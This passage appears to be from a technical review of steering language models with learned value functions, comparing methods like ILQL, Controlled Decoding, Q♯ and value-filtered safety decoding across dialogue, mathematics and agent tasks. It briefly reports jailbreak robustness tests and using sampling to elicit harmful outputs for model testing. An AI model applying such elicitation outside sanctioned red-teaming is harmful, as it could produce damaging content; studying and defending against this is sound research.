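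Large models have read far more varied text, and they can write out intermediate steps. A model that started at 91 and followed the edges backwards would need only lookups, and could then copy the path in the right order. The logits for the first node of the answer would only have to reflect what the model had already written. The star-graph result concerns what a single set of logits contains when the model must answer at once, and it leaves open how much look-ahead a large model's logits contain.

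The results on backtracking come from short texts. If the number of steps grows with the square of the length, a text of 32 tokens needs around a thousand steps and one of 10,000 tokens around a hundred million. The benefit also depended on the value network's design. When Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for Python functions, VGB was more accurate than tokenwise guidance if the value network received an average of the model's internal states over all the tokens written so far, but not when it received only the state at the latest token.

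## Trials on dialogue, summarisation and safety

In trials on ordinary text, researchers score the finished replies and usually plot average reward against divergence from the base model, with one point for each guidance strength. The better method gets more reward at the same divergence. These curves test the learned values and the rule for applying them, but they can't show which reading of the base logits is right, because both readings predict the same steered text.

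### Questions about pictures and comments on Reddit

Snell and colleagues tested ILQL on dialogue in 2022 with GPT-2 small. In the Visual Dialogue task, one agent asks questions about a picture it can't see and another answers them. The asking agent loses a point for each turn in which a separate model can't identify the picture from the conversation. A second version of the reward takes off two more points whenever the answer is "yes" or "no", and a stricter third version also penalises answers such as "I can't tell". The agent doesn't say the penalised words itself, so it has to avoid questions that lead the other speaker to say them. The average scores were:

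| Method | Original reward | Yes/no penalty | Strict penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on all dialogues | −5.25 | −10.85 | −15.16 |
| Fine-tuning on the best dialogues | −5.07 | −7.48 | −9.13 |
| Single-step values | −5.14 | −5.91 | −7.63 |
| ILQL | −5.21 | −5.57 | −6.57 |

The four methods scored about the same on the original reward, because the human dialogues in the training data were already close to the best possible. Steering helped when the reward was changed to one on which those dialogues scored badly. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't depend on the reward, so its first two scores are for the same behaviour, and the gap between them implies about 2.8 yes-or-no answers per dialogue. The ILQL agent trained with the yes/no penalty scored −5.41 on the original reward, which works out at about 0.08 such answers per dialogue. It was almost as good at getting the picture identified.

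As in Wordle, single-step values provided most of ILQL's improvement over fine-tuning, 94% with the yes/no penalty and 88% with the strict one. Each yes/no score has a margin of error of about 0.13 or 0.14, so ILQL's lead of 0.34 over single-step values is only suggestive. Its lead of 1.06 with the strict penalty is much clearer.

Snell and colleagues also used the same ILQL values to train a new policy, by giving high-advantage tokens more weight in the training loss. Its best score was −5.96, compared with −5.57 for adding the values to the logits. Its scores also varied far more across settings, with a standard deviation of 2.82 compared with 0.46. Token-level steering ran about four times faster than a version of ILQL that ranked complete utterances, and it performed better. Sodhi and colleagues later found the opposite, so the better choice seems to depend on the task.

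The second set of trials used four million Reddit comments. One reward came from a toxicity filter, which gave 0 to a harmless comment, −5 to a moderately toxic one and −10 to a toxic one. ILQL and single-step values both scored 0.0, while fine-tuning on only the harmless comments scored −0.74 and fine-tuning on all the comments scored −3.51.

For the other reward, a comment earned 10 if readers' votes on it were positive overall and 0 if they were negative. No one could vote on the generated comments, so a classifier predicted the votes. When the values were trained on real votes, ILQL scored 9.83, compared with 7.06 for fine-tuning on the best comments and 6.23 for single-step values. When they were trained on the classifier's predictions, ILQL and single-step values both scored 10.0. Repeated improvement therefore helped only with the real votes, which were noisier than the predictions.

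A perfect score from a classifier doesn't mean the comments were good. Both ILQL agents trained for votes averaged exactly −5.00 on the toxicity reward, with no measurable spread. The filter must have rated almost every comment moderately toxic, which suggests that steering had narrowed the output to a few similar ones.

### Reward and divergence in Controlled Decoding

Mudgal and colleagues plotted reward against divergence. They used PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, for the base model, the value functions and the learned reward models. They compared steering with best-of-K and with three ways to train the model's weights to increase reward: PPO (a standard reinforcement learning algorithm), DPO, and IPO (a variant of DPO). For best-of-K and blockwise selection, they plotted an upper bound on the divergence, so the true curves for these two methods may be better than the plotted ones.

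The first reward was the logarithm of reply length, which has no noise and makes it clear whether a method succeeded. Tokenwise guidance gave a better trade-off than PPO, DPO or IPO, with either CD-FUDGE or CD-Q values. Best-of-K and blockwise selection with CD-Q values were better still. The bounds help explain how blocks with K = 6 could match best-of-50. The bound is 2.93 for choosing the best of 50 and 0.96 for choosing the best of six, so three rounds of six allow about as much divergence as one round of 50. Three rounds of six can also lead to 216 different texts, although the base model generates only as many tokens as in six full replies.

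The reward model for helpfulness and harmlessness was trained on Anthropic's HH dataset, in which people chose between pairs of replies. PaLM 2-L, a larger model, then judged how often each method's reply was better than the base model's. Tokenwise guidance did little better than the trained baselines. Blockwise selection did much better with both kinds of values, but neither version matched best-of-K. On summaries of Reddit posts, blockwise selection with CD-Q beat IPO but again fell short of best-of-K.

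Best-of-K had a better judge of replies. Mudgal and colleagues checked how often each scorer preferred the same reply as the human annotators:

| Scorer | Training pairs | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 80.4% | 70.9% |
| CD-FUDGE values | 63.2% | 62.9% |
| CD-Q values | 62.4% | 63.1% |

Guessing would score 50%. The replies in this test were complete, so the value functions had nothing left to predict and should have matched the reward model. Difficulty predicting how a reply would continue therefore doesn't explain the eight-point gap on the test pairs. Mudgal and colleagues attribute the gap to noisy training data. It may also have arisen partly because the value functions were trained on Reddit conversations but tested on replies from the HH dataset. When the reward was reply length, for which the CD-Q values were accurate, blockwise selection did match best-of-K.

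Another experiment with blockwise selection combined a reward for helpfulness and harmlessness with a penalty for length. Selecting on the first reward alone made replies longer. Adding the penalty brought the length back to normal but lowered the win rate, so some of the original gain depended on longer replies. The experiment can't show whether the longer replies were more useful or the judging model was biased towards length. Mudgal and colleagues also transferred their value functions to other base models and combined the functions with DPO.

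### Why guiding every token did worse

Noisy value estimates are one likely reason for the weak tokenwise results on helpfulness. One more token usually changes a reply's expected reward very little, so the true differences between candidate tokens can be smaller than the errors in their estimated values. Strengthening the guidance multiplies the errors as well as the true differences. When guidance is weak and the errors are independent between candidates, the gain in reward at a given divergence is proportional to the correlation between the candidates' estimated and true values.

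If the errors are twice as large as the true differences between single tokens, the correlation is 1/√5, or 0.45, and more than half of the possible gain is lost. Over a block of 32 tokens, the true differences accumulate. If each token contributes equally, they grow by a factor of √32, or about 5.7. If the errors stay the same size, the correlation rises to 0.94.

But noise can't be the whole explanation. For reply length, the noisy CD-FUDGE values worked well token by token and poorly in blocks, the reverse of what this calculation predicts. Perhaps candidates for the same next token share most of their error, which the softmax cancels, while the errors for longer blocks differ more.

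The choice of target could also be at fault. Under tokenwise guidance, the assumption behind Q^ref is wrong at every token except the last. Blockwise selection relies on this assumption only once per block, and best-of-K doesn't need it because it scores finished replies. Compounding errors, which Rohatgi and colleagues demonstrated in small problems, are another possible cause. A 128-token reply requires 128 decisions under tokenwise guidance, but only four under blockwise selection with 32-token blocks.

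Mudgal and colleagues varied the block size and found that larger blocks did better, but all three explanations predict this, so the experiment can't distinguish between them. It probably also exaggerates the benefit of larger blocks, because the bound on divergence is less accurate for small ones. If the base model gives the next token a probability of 99%, four one-token samples will nearly always be identical and selecting among them will change almost nothing, but the bound still increases by 0.64.

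### Training the values on steered text

Changing the text used to train the values can also improve steering. In *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (2025, ACL 2026), Liu, Li and colleagues mainly argue that the base model's own replies include few like the steered model's, which is also why Q♯ uses mixed training data. Stronger guidance makes the two models' replies differ more, so the value estimates become less reliable.

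Their remedy, iterative value refinement, works in rounds:

1. The base model writes four replies to each prompt and a reward model scores them. The value network trains on these scores as in CD-FUDGE.
2. The base model, steered by these values with λ = 2, writes four new replies to each prompt, and training continues on their scores.
3. Further rounds repeat the second step with the latest values.

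In the second round, the network also learns to predict the average reward when the steered model writes the rest of the text, whereas Q♯ has the base model write the endings. In the two-branch example at η = 0.1, the first round would give the right-hand branch its base-policy value of 0.05. But once the steered model reaches that branch, it wins 99.9% of the time, so with enough data the second round would give the branch a value of 0.999. The left-hand branch stays at 0.1, so the model would now almost always go right. This fixes the error in Q^ref, but 0.999 is above the KL-optimal value of 0.70 because it leaves out the penalty for later divergence. Liu and colleagues define their optimal value without that penalty, although they use this value in the formula for the KL-optimal policy.

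Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B to write summaries and Llama-3-8B for dialogue, using models with about a billion parameters for the rewards and values. On summaries, refined values reached a reward of about 3.5 at a divergence of 0.8, while FUDGE, Value Augmented Sampling and ARGS stayed below 3.2 and their rewards started to fall once the divergence passed 0.4. On dialogue, at a divergence of 0.3, refined values reached 1.75, Value Augmented Sampling 1.5 and FUDGE 1.3. DPO levelled off at 1.65. These divergences are measured at the token level, so they aren't comparable with the whole-text totals in Controlled Decoding.

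They also tested the values in a blockwise search that keeps several unfinished texts at once and ignores divergence. The average rewards were:

| Source of values | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 3.55 | 2.1 |
| FUDGE | 4.05 | about 2.7 |
| Value Augmented Sampling | 4.15 | about 2.7 |
| Refinement, first round only | 4.25 | 2.8 |
| Refinement, two rounds | 4.3 | 3.1 |

Training on steered text in a second round raised the reward by 0.3 on dialogue but only 0.05 on summaries. The gain on dialogue probably comes from the steered text rather than from the second round's larger training set, because in a separate test on dialogue, raising the number of base-model replies per prompt from four to five helped only slightly. A third round raised the reward only to 3.15.

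In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the refined method's dialogue replies beat the base model's 77.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% for DPO and 68.5% for Value Augmented Sampling. With 300 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the lead over DPO is uncertain. Liu and colleagues estimate that training the refined method took half as much computation as DPO, but eight times as much as FUDGE or Value Augmented Sampling.

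The reward doesn't measure everything that matters in a reply. In one example, the refined method's answer says that sharks have mostly soft skeletons and so "can't easily go extinct".

Liu and colleagues also tested the values against jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. With values trained on its own replies, Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from 92.9% safe responses to 96.1%. A version of Llama 3 with its safety training removed went from 65.3% to 86.2%. The test set had only 200 prompts, so the first gain could be partly chance, but the second is too large for that.

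Another of their tests bears on the weakness of tokenwise guidance. They used the values at only every second token and let the base model choose the tokens between, which gave the highest rewards for a given divergence on both summaries and dialogue. Most of the adjustments were unnecessary, since using the values at every fourth token did about as well as using them at every token. Using them at every token took 2.7 times as long on summaries and 4.4 times as long on dialogue as using them at every fourth.

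### Filtering tokens instead of reweighting them

Safety is a natural case for intervening less, because most replies from a modern chat model are already safe. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, replace the exponential weights with a cutoff. V(sa) is the base-policy value, here the probability of a safe reply. The filter removes every token whose value is below a threshold c and rescales the rest:

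π_c(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) if V(sa) ≥ c, and 0 otherwise

In the complaint example, a threshold of 0.4 removes "unable" and leaves "sorry" and "checking" with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, the same ratio as in the base model. The average value rises to 0.725, with a divergence of 0.92 from the base model. Exponential reweighting could reach the same average with a divergence of 0.67, so filtering departs further from the base model where it removes candidates. However, filtering has the advantage of changing nothing where every candidate passes, while reweighting at a fixed strength changes the probabilities wherever the values differ.

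Einbinder and colleagues prove a limit on how often the filter disturbs a reply that would have been safe anyway. If p is the probability that the base model answers a prompt safely, the share of its safe replies that ever fall below the threshold is at most

c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p

They prove this with a martingale, a random quantity whose expected next value equals its current one, but simple counting gives the same result. When a reply's value first drops below 0.3, more than 70% of its possible continuations are unsafe, so for every three safe replies the filter interrupts, it interrupts at least seven unsafe ones. If the base model is safe 90% of the time, ten replies in a hundred are unsafe. The filter can then interrupt at most 4.3 of the 90 safe replies, or 4.8%.

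With exact values, a tiny threshold would make every reply safe and interrupt almost no safe ones, provided the prompt itself starts above the threshold. At the last token the value is 1 for a safe reply and 0 for an unsafe one, so any threshold above zero rules out every unsafe ending. At least one token would always pass the filter, because the best next token never has a lower value than the text so far. Some of the corrections might still come awkwardly late.

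Learned values contain errors, so the bound no longer applies to them directly. Einbinder and colleagues instead calibrate the threshold on replies already known to be safe. For each reply, they record the lowest estimated value at any token. With 999 such replies and a target of interrupting at most 5% of safe replies, they choose the highest threshold that would interrupt no more than 49 of them. This guarantees that the target is met on average for new safe replies drawn in the same way, however poor the value estimates are. Worse estimates lead to a lower threshold, which catches fewer unsafe replies.

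The program draws several candidates for the next token from the base model and takes the first one that passes. If none passes, it takes the candidate with the highest value. The value function is a small network that takes the base model's internal state as input.

Einbinder and colleagues compared filtering with Controlled Decoding, ARGS and CARDS, a method based on rejection sampling. They tested Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-4-E4B on three sets of safety prompts, and all the methods used the same learned values. At a given level of safety, filtered replies were much more similar to the base model's than the other methods' replies were. Filtering's trade-off between safety and helpfulness was about equal to the other methods' and sometimes better. On HH, the team also separated the prompts by whether the output was safe. For safe outputs, the other methods reduced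 safety, similarity and helpfulness, while filtering showed no significant loss. For unsafe outputs, filtering did about as well as the rest, so its advantage came from leaving good replies alone. The same Llama model labelled the training data and judged the results, so any quirks in how it rates safety would favour every steered method.

The case for robustness to errors in the values is weaker. Under exponential reweighting, an error of up to ε in each value can in theory move at most a fraction tanh(λε/2) of the probability. With ε = 0.1, that is 10% at λ = 2 and 46% at λ = 10. Such errors affect the filter only if a token's value is within ε of the threshold. But if the threshold in the complaint example were exactly 0.5, any underestimate of the value of "checking" would remove it and shift 25% of the probability to "sorry".

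Einbinder and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to the values at each step. Filtering gave more harmless replies than Controlled Decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons:

| Dataset | Base model | Filtering, no noise | Filtering, most noise | Controlled Decoding, no noise | Controlled Decoding, most noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 84% | 93.5% | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 93.5% | 87.5% | 79.5% | 79.5% |
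| BeaverTails | 86% | 92.5% | 89.5% | 88.5% | 87.0% |

Without added noise, filtering scored higher than Controlled Decoding on all three datasets. Noise lowered filtering's score more than Controlled Decoding's on PKU-SafeRLHF and BeaverTails, although standard errors of around two points make the smaller changes hard to interpret. Controlled Decoding also ran at λ = 0.2, where it barely used the values, so noise in them could do it little harm. The values lie between 0 and 1, and at that strength even the largest possible difference between two tokens changes their relative odds by only 22%.

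## Trials on mathematics, search and agents

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, so the reward in these trials doesn't depend on a judging model. Zhou and colleagues used such problems to compare Controlled Decoding, which guides the model with Q^ref, with their own method, Q♯, which uses Q*. The base models were Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Q♯ used a value network with one billion parameters, two rounds of training and η = 0.1. They tested the models on all 1,319 test problems in GSM8K and 500 problems from MATH. For the voting score, each model answered every problem eight times and its most common answer counted.

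| Problems and base model | Method | One answer | Vote of eight | KL from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 | Base model | 69.1% | 85.8% | 0 |
| | Q^ref | 77.8% | 87.2% | 6.39 |
| | Q♯ | 78.4% | 88.1% | 2.65 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 | Base model | 82.9% | 90.5% | 0 |
| | Q^ref | 84.5% | 90.9% | 7.43 |
| | Q♯ | 85.1% | 91.4% | 3.67 |
| MATH, Llama 3 | Base model | 25.4% | 34.3% | 0 |
| | Q^ref | 24.9% | 34.3% | 15.27 |
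| | Q♯ | 27.1% | 37.9% | 7.14 |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 | Base model | 43.9% | 57.0% | 0 |
| | Q^ref | 45.3% | 59.0% | 26.8 |
| | Q♯ | 46.7% | 60.1% | 8.69 |

### A small gain in accuracy and a large one in divergence

With one answer per problem, Q♯ beat Q^ref in all four settings, but never by more than 2.2 points. The standard error of each score is about one point on GSM8K and two on MATH, so none of these differences is convincing alone. Their consistent direction suggests a real but small advantage.

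The difference in divergence is much larger, with Q♯ moving 51% to 68% less far from the base model than Q^ref. Some of this follows from the formulas. If two candidate tokens lead to a right answer 90% and 80% of the time, then at η = 0.1 Q^ref multiplies the odds of the better token by 2.7 and Q♯ by only 1.1. If the success rates are 2% and 1%, Q^ref multiplies the odds by 1.1 and Q♯ by 2.0. Q♯ therefore changes the odds most where nearly every continuation fails, and changes them little where the base model would probably succeed anyway. Weaker guidance would also reduce the divergence of Q^ref, but when Zhou and colleagues varied the strength on GSM8K, Q♯ still performed better at equal divergence.

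Even Q♯ diverged from the base model much more than its accuracy required. On GSM8K with Llama 3, it solved an additional 9.3% of the problems. If the base model had solved each of those problems only 1% of the time, making a right answer certain would require a divergence of log 100, or 4.6, on each one. That averages 0.43 over the whole test, but Q♯'s divergence was 2.65. Most of it probably came from errors in the learned values, which shift probability between equally good tokens.

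### The same values as a ranker

A vote of eight unsteered answers scored 85.8% on GSM8K with Llama 3, compared with 78.4% for one steered answer. Han and colleagues estimate that steering an 8B model with a one-billion-parameter network that scores 20 candidates per token multiplies the computation per answer by about 3.5. Eight steered answers therefore take about as much computation as 28 unsteered ones, so the votes in the table compare equal numbers of answers but not equal computation.

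The value network can also score finished solutions, which takes only one call per solution. Zhou and colleagues tried two ways of using these scores. One keeps the solution with the highest value, and the other adds up the values of all solutions that reach the same answer and picks the answer with the largest total.

| Problems and base model | Source of the eight answers | Plain vote | Highest value | Vote weighted by value |
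|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 | Base model | 85.8% | 85.9% | 88.5% |
| | Q♯ | 88.1% | 86.0% | 89.2% |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 | Base model | 57.0% | 54.0% | 59.2% |
| | Q♯ | 60.1% | 54.0% | 60.6% |

Steering adds little once the values rank the answers, because steering and ranking use the same learned information. Picking the answer with the highest value gives the same accuracy with or without steering, to within a tenth of a point. With the weighted vote, steering adds 0.7 points on GSM8K and 1.4 on MATH. On GSM8K, a weighted vote over unsteered answers scored slightly higher than a plain vote over steered ones and used about a third of the computation.

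### Tree search over tokens and lines

A value function can also guide a search, which falls between changing every token and ranking whole answers. The program generates alternative continuations, scores the unfinished texts and extends the promising ones. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, did this with the value network from PPO training, which developers usually discard. PPO trains this network alongside the language model to predict the reward the model will earn from an unfinished text, minus the penalty for later divergence. The search used the PPO-trained model as its base model.

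Their method, PPO-MCTS, builds a small tree of possible continuations before it writes each token. It grows the tree one text at a time. To decide which text to score next, it starts from the current text and repeatedly moves to the token with the highest

Q(s, a) + c × π_ref(a | s) × √N(s) / (1 + N(sa))

where N counts earlier visits and c is a constant. The value network scores the new text, and the program updates the averages on the path that led there. After 50 such rounds, it chooses the next token according to how often the search visited each candidate. The base probabilities direct the early visits, but their term shrinks as a token accumulates visits, and the values increasingly determine where the search goes.

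In one test, the model had to continue negative prompts in a positive tone. Sampling from it directly succeeded 52% of the time, and the tree search raised this to 87%. Choosing the best of 50 complete continuations with the value network did no better than direct sampling, at 51%. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the tree, because the search used the true reward whenever it reached the end of a text, while best-of-50 relied on the value network throughout. Liu, Cohen and colleagues estimate that searching with 50 rounds per token takes about 100 times as long as ordinary sampling, before savings from reusing parts of the tree.

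On dialogue, the search raised the average reward only from 1.72 to 1.75. A simpler method, which sampled among the base model's most likely tokens by value alone, cut the reward to 0.89. The values were useful only when combined with the base model's probabilities for those tokens.

Searching over whole lines of a solution takes far fewer decisions than searching over tokens. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) did this in *Improving Multi-step Reasoning for LLMs with Deliberative Planning*. They named their method Q*, but its values are the best reward achievable with no penalty for diverging from the base model. To label a line for training, they had the base model finish the solution many times from that line, and set the label to 1 if any attempt reached the right answer.

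Their search keeps a list of unfinished solutions. It always takes the most promising one and asks the base model for six possible next lines, then adds the six longer solutions to the list. A solution's score is the highest value among its possible next lines, plus an optional score for the lines already written. The base probabilities affect which lines the model proposes but not how the search ranks them. The program collects six complete solutions per problem and returns the one with the highest score. With the same value network, the results were:

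| Task and base model | One answer | Best-of-K | Best-first search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 2 7B | 65.2% | 74.5% | 78.8% |
| MATH, Llama 2 7B | 41.9% | 46.8% | 49.1% |
| MATH, DeepSeek-Math 7B | 50.8% | 54.3% | 55.4% |
| Python programs, CodeQwen1.5 7B | 74.6% | 75.0% | 77.0% |

Both Llama 2 models had already been fine-tuned for mathematics, and the search for programs also penalised code with syntax errors. On MATH, the advantage of search over best-of-K fell from 2.3 points to 1.1 with the stronger base model. These comparisons probably favour search, because it generates six versions of every line in a solution. One complete solution therefore requires as much text as six independent ones, and the search continued until it had six complete solutions.

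### Search at equal cost on reasoning models

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens of working before they answer, and this working doesn't divide neatly into steps. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) therefore searched over blocks of 4,096 tokens. Their base models were versions of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained on solutions from its R1 model. These models stop at 16,384 tokens, so a solution has at most four blocks, whereas tokenwise guidance would intervene thousands of times.

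They trained a value network with 1.5 billion parameters on 2.5 million solutions to 45,000 problems. For each problem, models of four sizes wrote a total of 14 solutions. The smallest model then completed each one again from four random points. The network learned to predict whether the result would be right, wrong or unfinished, so its estimate of the chance of a right answer is the base-policy value for the smallest model.

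With a budget of 256 solutions, the search keeps 128 unfinished solutions. The base model writes two continuations of each, and the search keeps the 128 with the highest values. For larger budgets, it also splits the work into several independent searches, which keeps the solutions more varied. At the end, it chooses an answer by a vote among the finished solutions, weighted by their values. As in best-first search, the base probabilities are used only to sample candidates.

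This design makes a fair comparison with voting easy. Search and voting generate about the same amount of text for the same budget, and scoring the blocks adds less than 1% to the computation. The tests used 120 problems from four American school competitions held in 2024 and 2025:

| Base model | Solutions per problem | One answer | Majority vote | Value-guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 256 | 19.4% | 39.7% | 45.7% |
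| 7B | 128 | 38.2% | 50.5% | 56.4% |
| 14B | 64 | 49.8% | 59.6% | 61.0% |

For the 1.5B model, weighting the vote by value without search gave 43.2%. The weighting therefore contributed 3.5 of the six points gained over a majority vote, and search contributed the other 2.5, or three problems out of 120. When Wang, Zhou and colleagues returned the single solution with the highest value instead of holding a vote, search gave no clear improvement over best-of-K. At least one of 256 unsteered solutions was right for 63.9% of the problems, so better values could still improve accuracy a good deal.

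A control experiment kept the same procedure and weighted vote but chose the blocks at random. Accuracy fell, which confirmed that the values helped during the search itself. Part of the benefit may come from more solutions finishing within the length limit. Up to half of the 1.5B model's unsteered solutions reached that limit, and the value network counts an unfinished solution as a failure. Solutions from the search were 12% shorter on average.

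The gain nearly disappeared with the 14B model, and on one of the four competitions search scored 59.6%, compared with 67.0% for a majority vote. Wang, Zhou and colleagues suggest that the value network, trained on the 1.5B model's completions, was less accurate on the larger model's reasoning. The 14B test also had the smallest budget, so the effect of the budget is hard to separate from that of the value network.

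They also varied the block size from 16 to 16,384 tokens. Accuracy was highest at 4,096 and fell with smaller blocks. This fits the results on dialogue. Wang, Zhou and colleagues likewise argue that guiding every token may let errors build up.

### Choosing an agent's next action

An agent acts in an environment and reads the response before it acts again. A bad action can waste limited steps or end the task, and ranking finished attempts requires restarting the task for each one. *QLASS* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) instead trained values for single actions. The base agent was Llama-2-7B-Chat, fine-tuned on expert demonstrations. It acted in three text environments: WebShop (online shopping), SciWorld (school science experiments) and ALFWorld (household chores).

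To collect training data, the agent tried each task repeatedly, and the program arranged its attempts as a tree, with those that began with the same actions sharing a branch until they diverged. The environments give a reward only at the end, so the values of earlier actions are calculated backwards from it. Each action gets the highest value among the actions that followed it, reduced slightly for each step if the designer wants to discount later rewards. This assumes that the agent can repeat its best attempt. If the environment responds randomly, the highest value could reflect luck, much as the closed form for Q* fails when an action leads to a coin toss.

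During a test, the base agent proposes several actions, each with brief reasoning, and carries out the one with the highest predicted value. Its probabilities don't affect this choice. The table gives average rewards, multiplied by 100. For SciWorld and ALFWorld, it covers types of case absent from training.

| Environment | Average steps in a demonstration | Fine-tuned agent | Best-of-6 | QLASS |
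|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 4.9 | 63.1 | 67.9 | 70.3 |
| SciWorld | 14.4 | 53.0 | 57.6 | 66.4 |
| ALFWorld | 10.1 | 67.2 | 69.4 | 82.8 |

All the methods that searched during the test had the same budget. Best-of-6 chose its attempt by the true reward, which a deployed agent wouldn't know, so no other way of choosing among the same six attempts could have scored higher. QLASS still did better in all three environments. It scored 70.3 with 240,000 generated tokens per task, while best-of-K scored 68.4 with 400,000.

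The advantage was smallest in WebShop, where tasks are shortest. In ALFWorld, six complete attempts were barely better than one, which suggests that the agent tended to repeat the same mistake. Lin and colleagues describe one such case, in which the agent had to cool a lettuce and put it on the countertop. It did so, but then kept opening and closing the fridge until it ran out of steps. The value network gave closing the fridge a value of only 0.10, and the guided agent finished the task.

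Guidance also helped more when the agent was weaker to begin with. When Lin and colleagues cut the WebShop demonstrations from 1,938 to 1,000, the fine-tuned agent's score fell to 21.7. Best-of-6 scored 47.1, and QLASS scored 67.3, almost the same as its score with the full set.

### Resampling with exact base probabilities

The searches over lines, blocks and actions select candidates by value, so they have no target distribution and no direct control over divergence. Sequential Monte Carlo also keeps a population of unfinished texts, but it aims to sample from the optimal distribution, which is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/η). *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to language models, using learned scores called twist functions.

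The program writes K texts in parallel. After each new token, it gives every text a weight and draws K texts from the current set in proportion to the weights. Promising texts may appear several times in the new set, and poor ones tend to drop out. If q(a | s) is the probability with which the program proposed token a, and ψ is the twist function, the weight is

[π_ref(a | s) / q(a | s)] × ψ(sa) / ψ(s)

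The ideal twist is exp(V*(s)/η), the quantity that VGB also estimates, so ψ(sa) is the factor exp(Q*(s, a)/η) from the steering rule.

The sampler can propose tokens from the base model and steer only through the weights. In the complaint example at η = 0.5, a text that continues with "sorry" would then have a weight of 1.69, and one that continues with "unable" would have a weight of 0.63. The sampler can instead propose tokens by the steering rule, in proportion to π_ref(a | s) ψ(sa). Every weight is then 1 if the values are exact, so resampling is unnecessary. When the values are learned, the weights correct errors that tokenwise guidance would leave in the text.

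In Rohatgi and colleagues' three-letter example, a 10% overestimate makes the steering rule write too many a's, but resampling removes the surplus on average. The inflated estimate is in the denominator of the weight at the next token, where a text ending in a gets a weight of 0.95 and one ending in b gets 1.05. The weight for the last token uses the true reward in place of the learned twist, so with enough texts the output approaches the target even if the twists are inaccurate, although poor twists can require impractically many texts.

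Zhao and colleagues found the method effective for eliciting harmful outputs to test a model, writing reviews with a chosen sentiment and filling gaps in a text. Proposals from the base model came close to the target distribution but could require many parallel texts, and generating K texts takes K times as much compute as generating one. If resampling happens only once, after the texts are complete, the method becomes a softer version of best-of-K that picks an answer with probability proportional to its weight instead of always taking the best.

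The weights also measure how well a sampler works. Their averages give a lower bound on the logarithm of the target's normalising constant, and an exact sample from the target gives an upper bound. The gap between the bounds limits the KL divergence between the sampler's distribution and the target, in both directions. Most of the other trials report only reward and distance from the base model, so readers can't tell whether a method has missed some of the good answers.

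### Value bonuses for a molecule generator

*Q-Steer* (Wang, Bi and Song, 2026) returns to adding values to logits, in models that write molecules as strings of characters. The aim is to find molecules that score well on a chosen property, with at most 10,000 calls to the scoring program per run. Unlike in the other trials, a training algorithm updates the generator's weights after each batch of scored molecules. The value network stays fixed during the run, after learning to predict a molecule's final score from the string so far and a candidate next token.

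The bonus for each token is

β × (Q(s, a) − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation are over all the tokens allowed at that point. The main trials used β = 0.5 and limited the bonus to between −5 and 5. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the guidance strength vary from token to token. If every candidate is almost equally good, the division enlarges the tiny differences between their estimated values, including any errors, to the same size as differences that matter.

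The trials covered 23 tasks, two kinds of generator (a recurrent network and a Transformer) and four training algorithms, with three runs of each combination. The average score of the distinct, valid molecules rose by 0.033 to 0.049 for all eight pairs of generator and algorithm. For each pair, it rose on 18 to 20 of the 23 tasks.

Control runs with the recurrent network and PPO tested whether the values themselves were responsible:

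| Values added | Change in average score | Tasks improved |
|---|---|---|
| Learned token values | +0.034 | 19 of 23 |
| The same value for every token | +0.002 | 12 of 23 |
| Learned values assigned to the wrong tokens | −0.046 | 3 of 23 |

The values in the second row cancel in the softmax, so that row indicates how much results vary by chance. The third row rules out the explanation that any disturbance of the logits would have helped.

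The average improved, but the molecules became less varied. The share of valid molecules that were distinct fell for every pair, by 21 percentage points in the worst case and by less than one in the best. A chemist who needs one excellent molecule may also gain little. The average score of the ten best molecules improved on only 7 to 10 of the 23 tasks with the recurrent network, depending on the training algorithm, and on 12 to 16 with the Transformer.

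In a smaller test on six tasks, raising β from 0.25 to 0.5 increased the gain in average score from 0.059 to 0.101, but raising it to 1.0 had almost no further effect. The steered and unsteered runs had equal numbers of scoring calls, but the value network also needed its own set of scored molecules for each task. Wang, Bi and Song count neither those scores nor the extra computation in the budget. The trials therefore do not show whether the training algorithms would have done as well if they had received the same scored molecules directly.

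## What happens when the base model is changed under the same values

Steering adds a learned value to the base model's logit for each token. Most experiments vary only the learned value, but some keep the value function fixed and remove, outweigh or replace the base logits, which helps to show what the base model contributes.

### Choosing tokens by value alone

The 2022 trials of ILQL by Snell and colleagues include runs that use no base logits and take the token with the highest Q-value at each step, as the steering rule does when λ grows without limit. The table gives the best score for each version. The last column gives α, the weight of the conservatism term, which lowers the Q-values of tokens that are rare in the training data.

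| Task | With base logits | Values alone | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Dialogue, original reward | −5.22 | −5.21 | 1.0 |
| Visual Dialogue, yes/no penalty | −5.69 | −5.57 | 1.0 |
| Visual Dialogue, strict penalty | −6.57 | −6.64 | 1.0 |
| Wordle, games from Twitter | −2.13 | −6.00 | 0.0001 |

On Visual Dialogue, the base logits made no measurable difference. In Wordle, removing them led to the worst possible score, six wrong guesses in every game, at all three settings of τ.

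The difference in α probably explains much of this contrast. Suppose that a token makes up a fraction f of the data in some context and has a fraction g of the probability in the softmax of the Q-values. For a fixed training target q(s, a), the combined loss is lowest when

Q(s, a) = q(s, a) + (α/2) × (1 − g/f)

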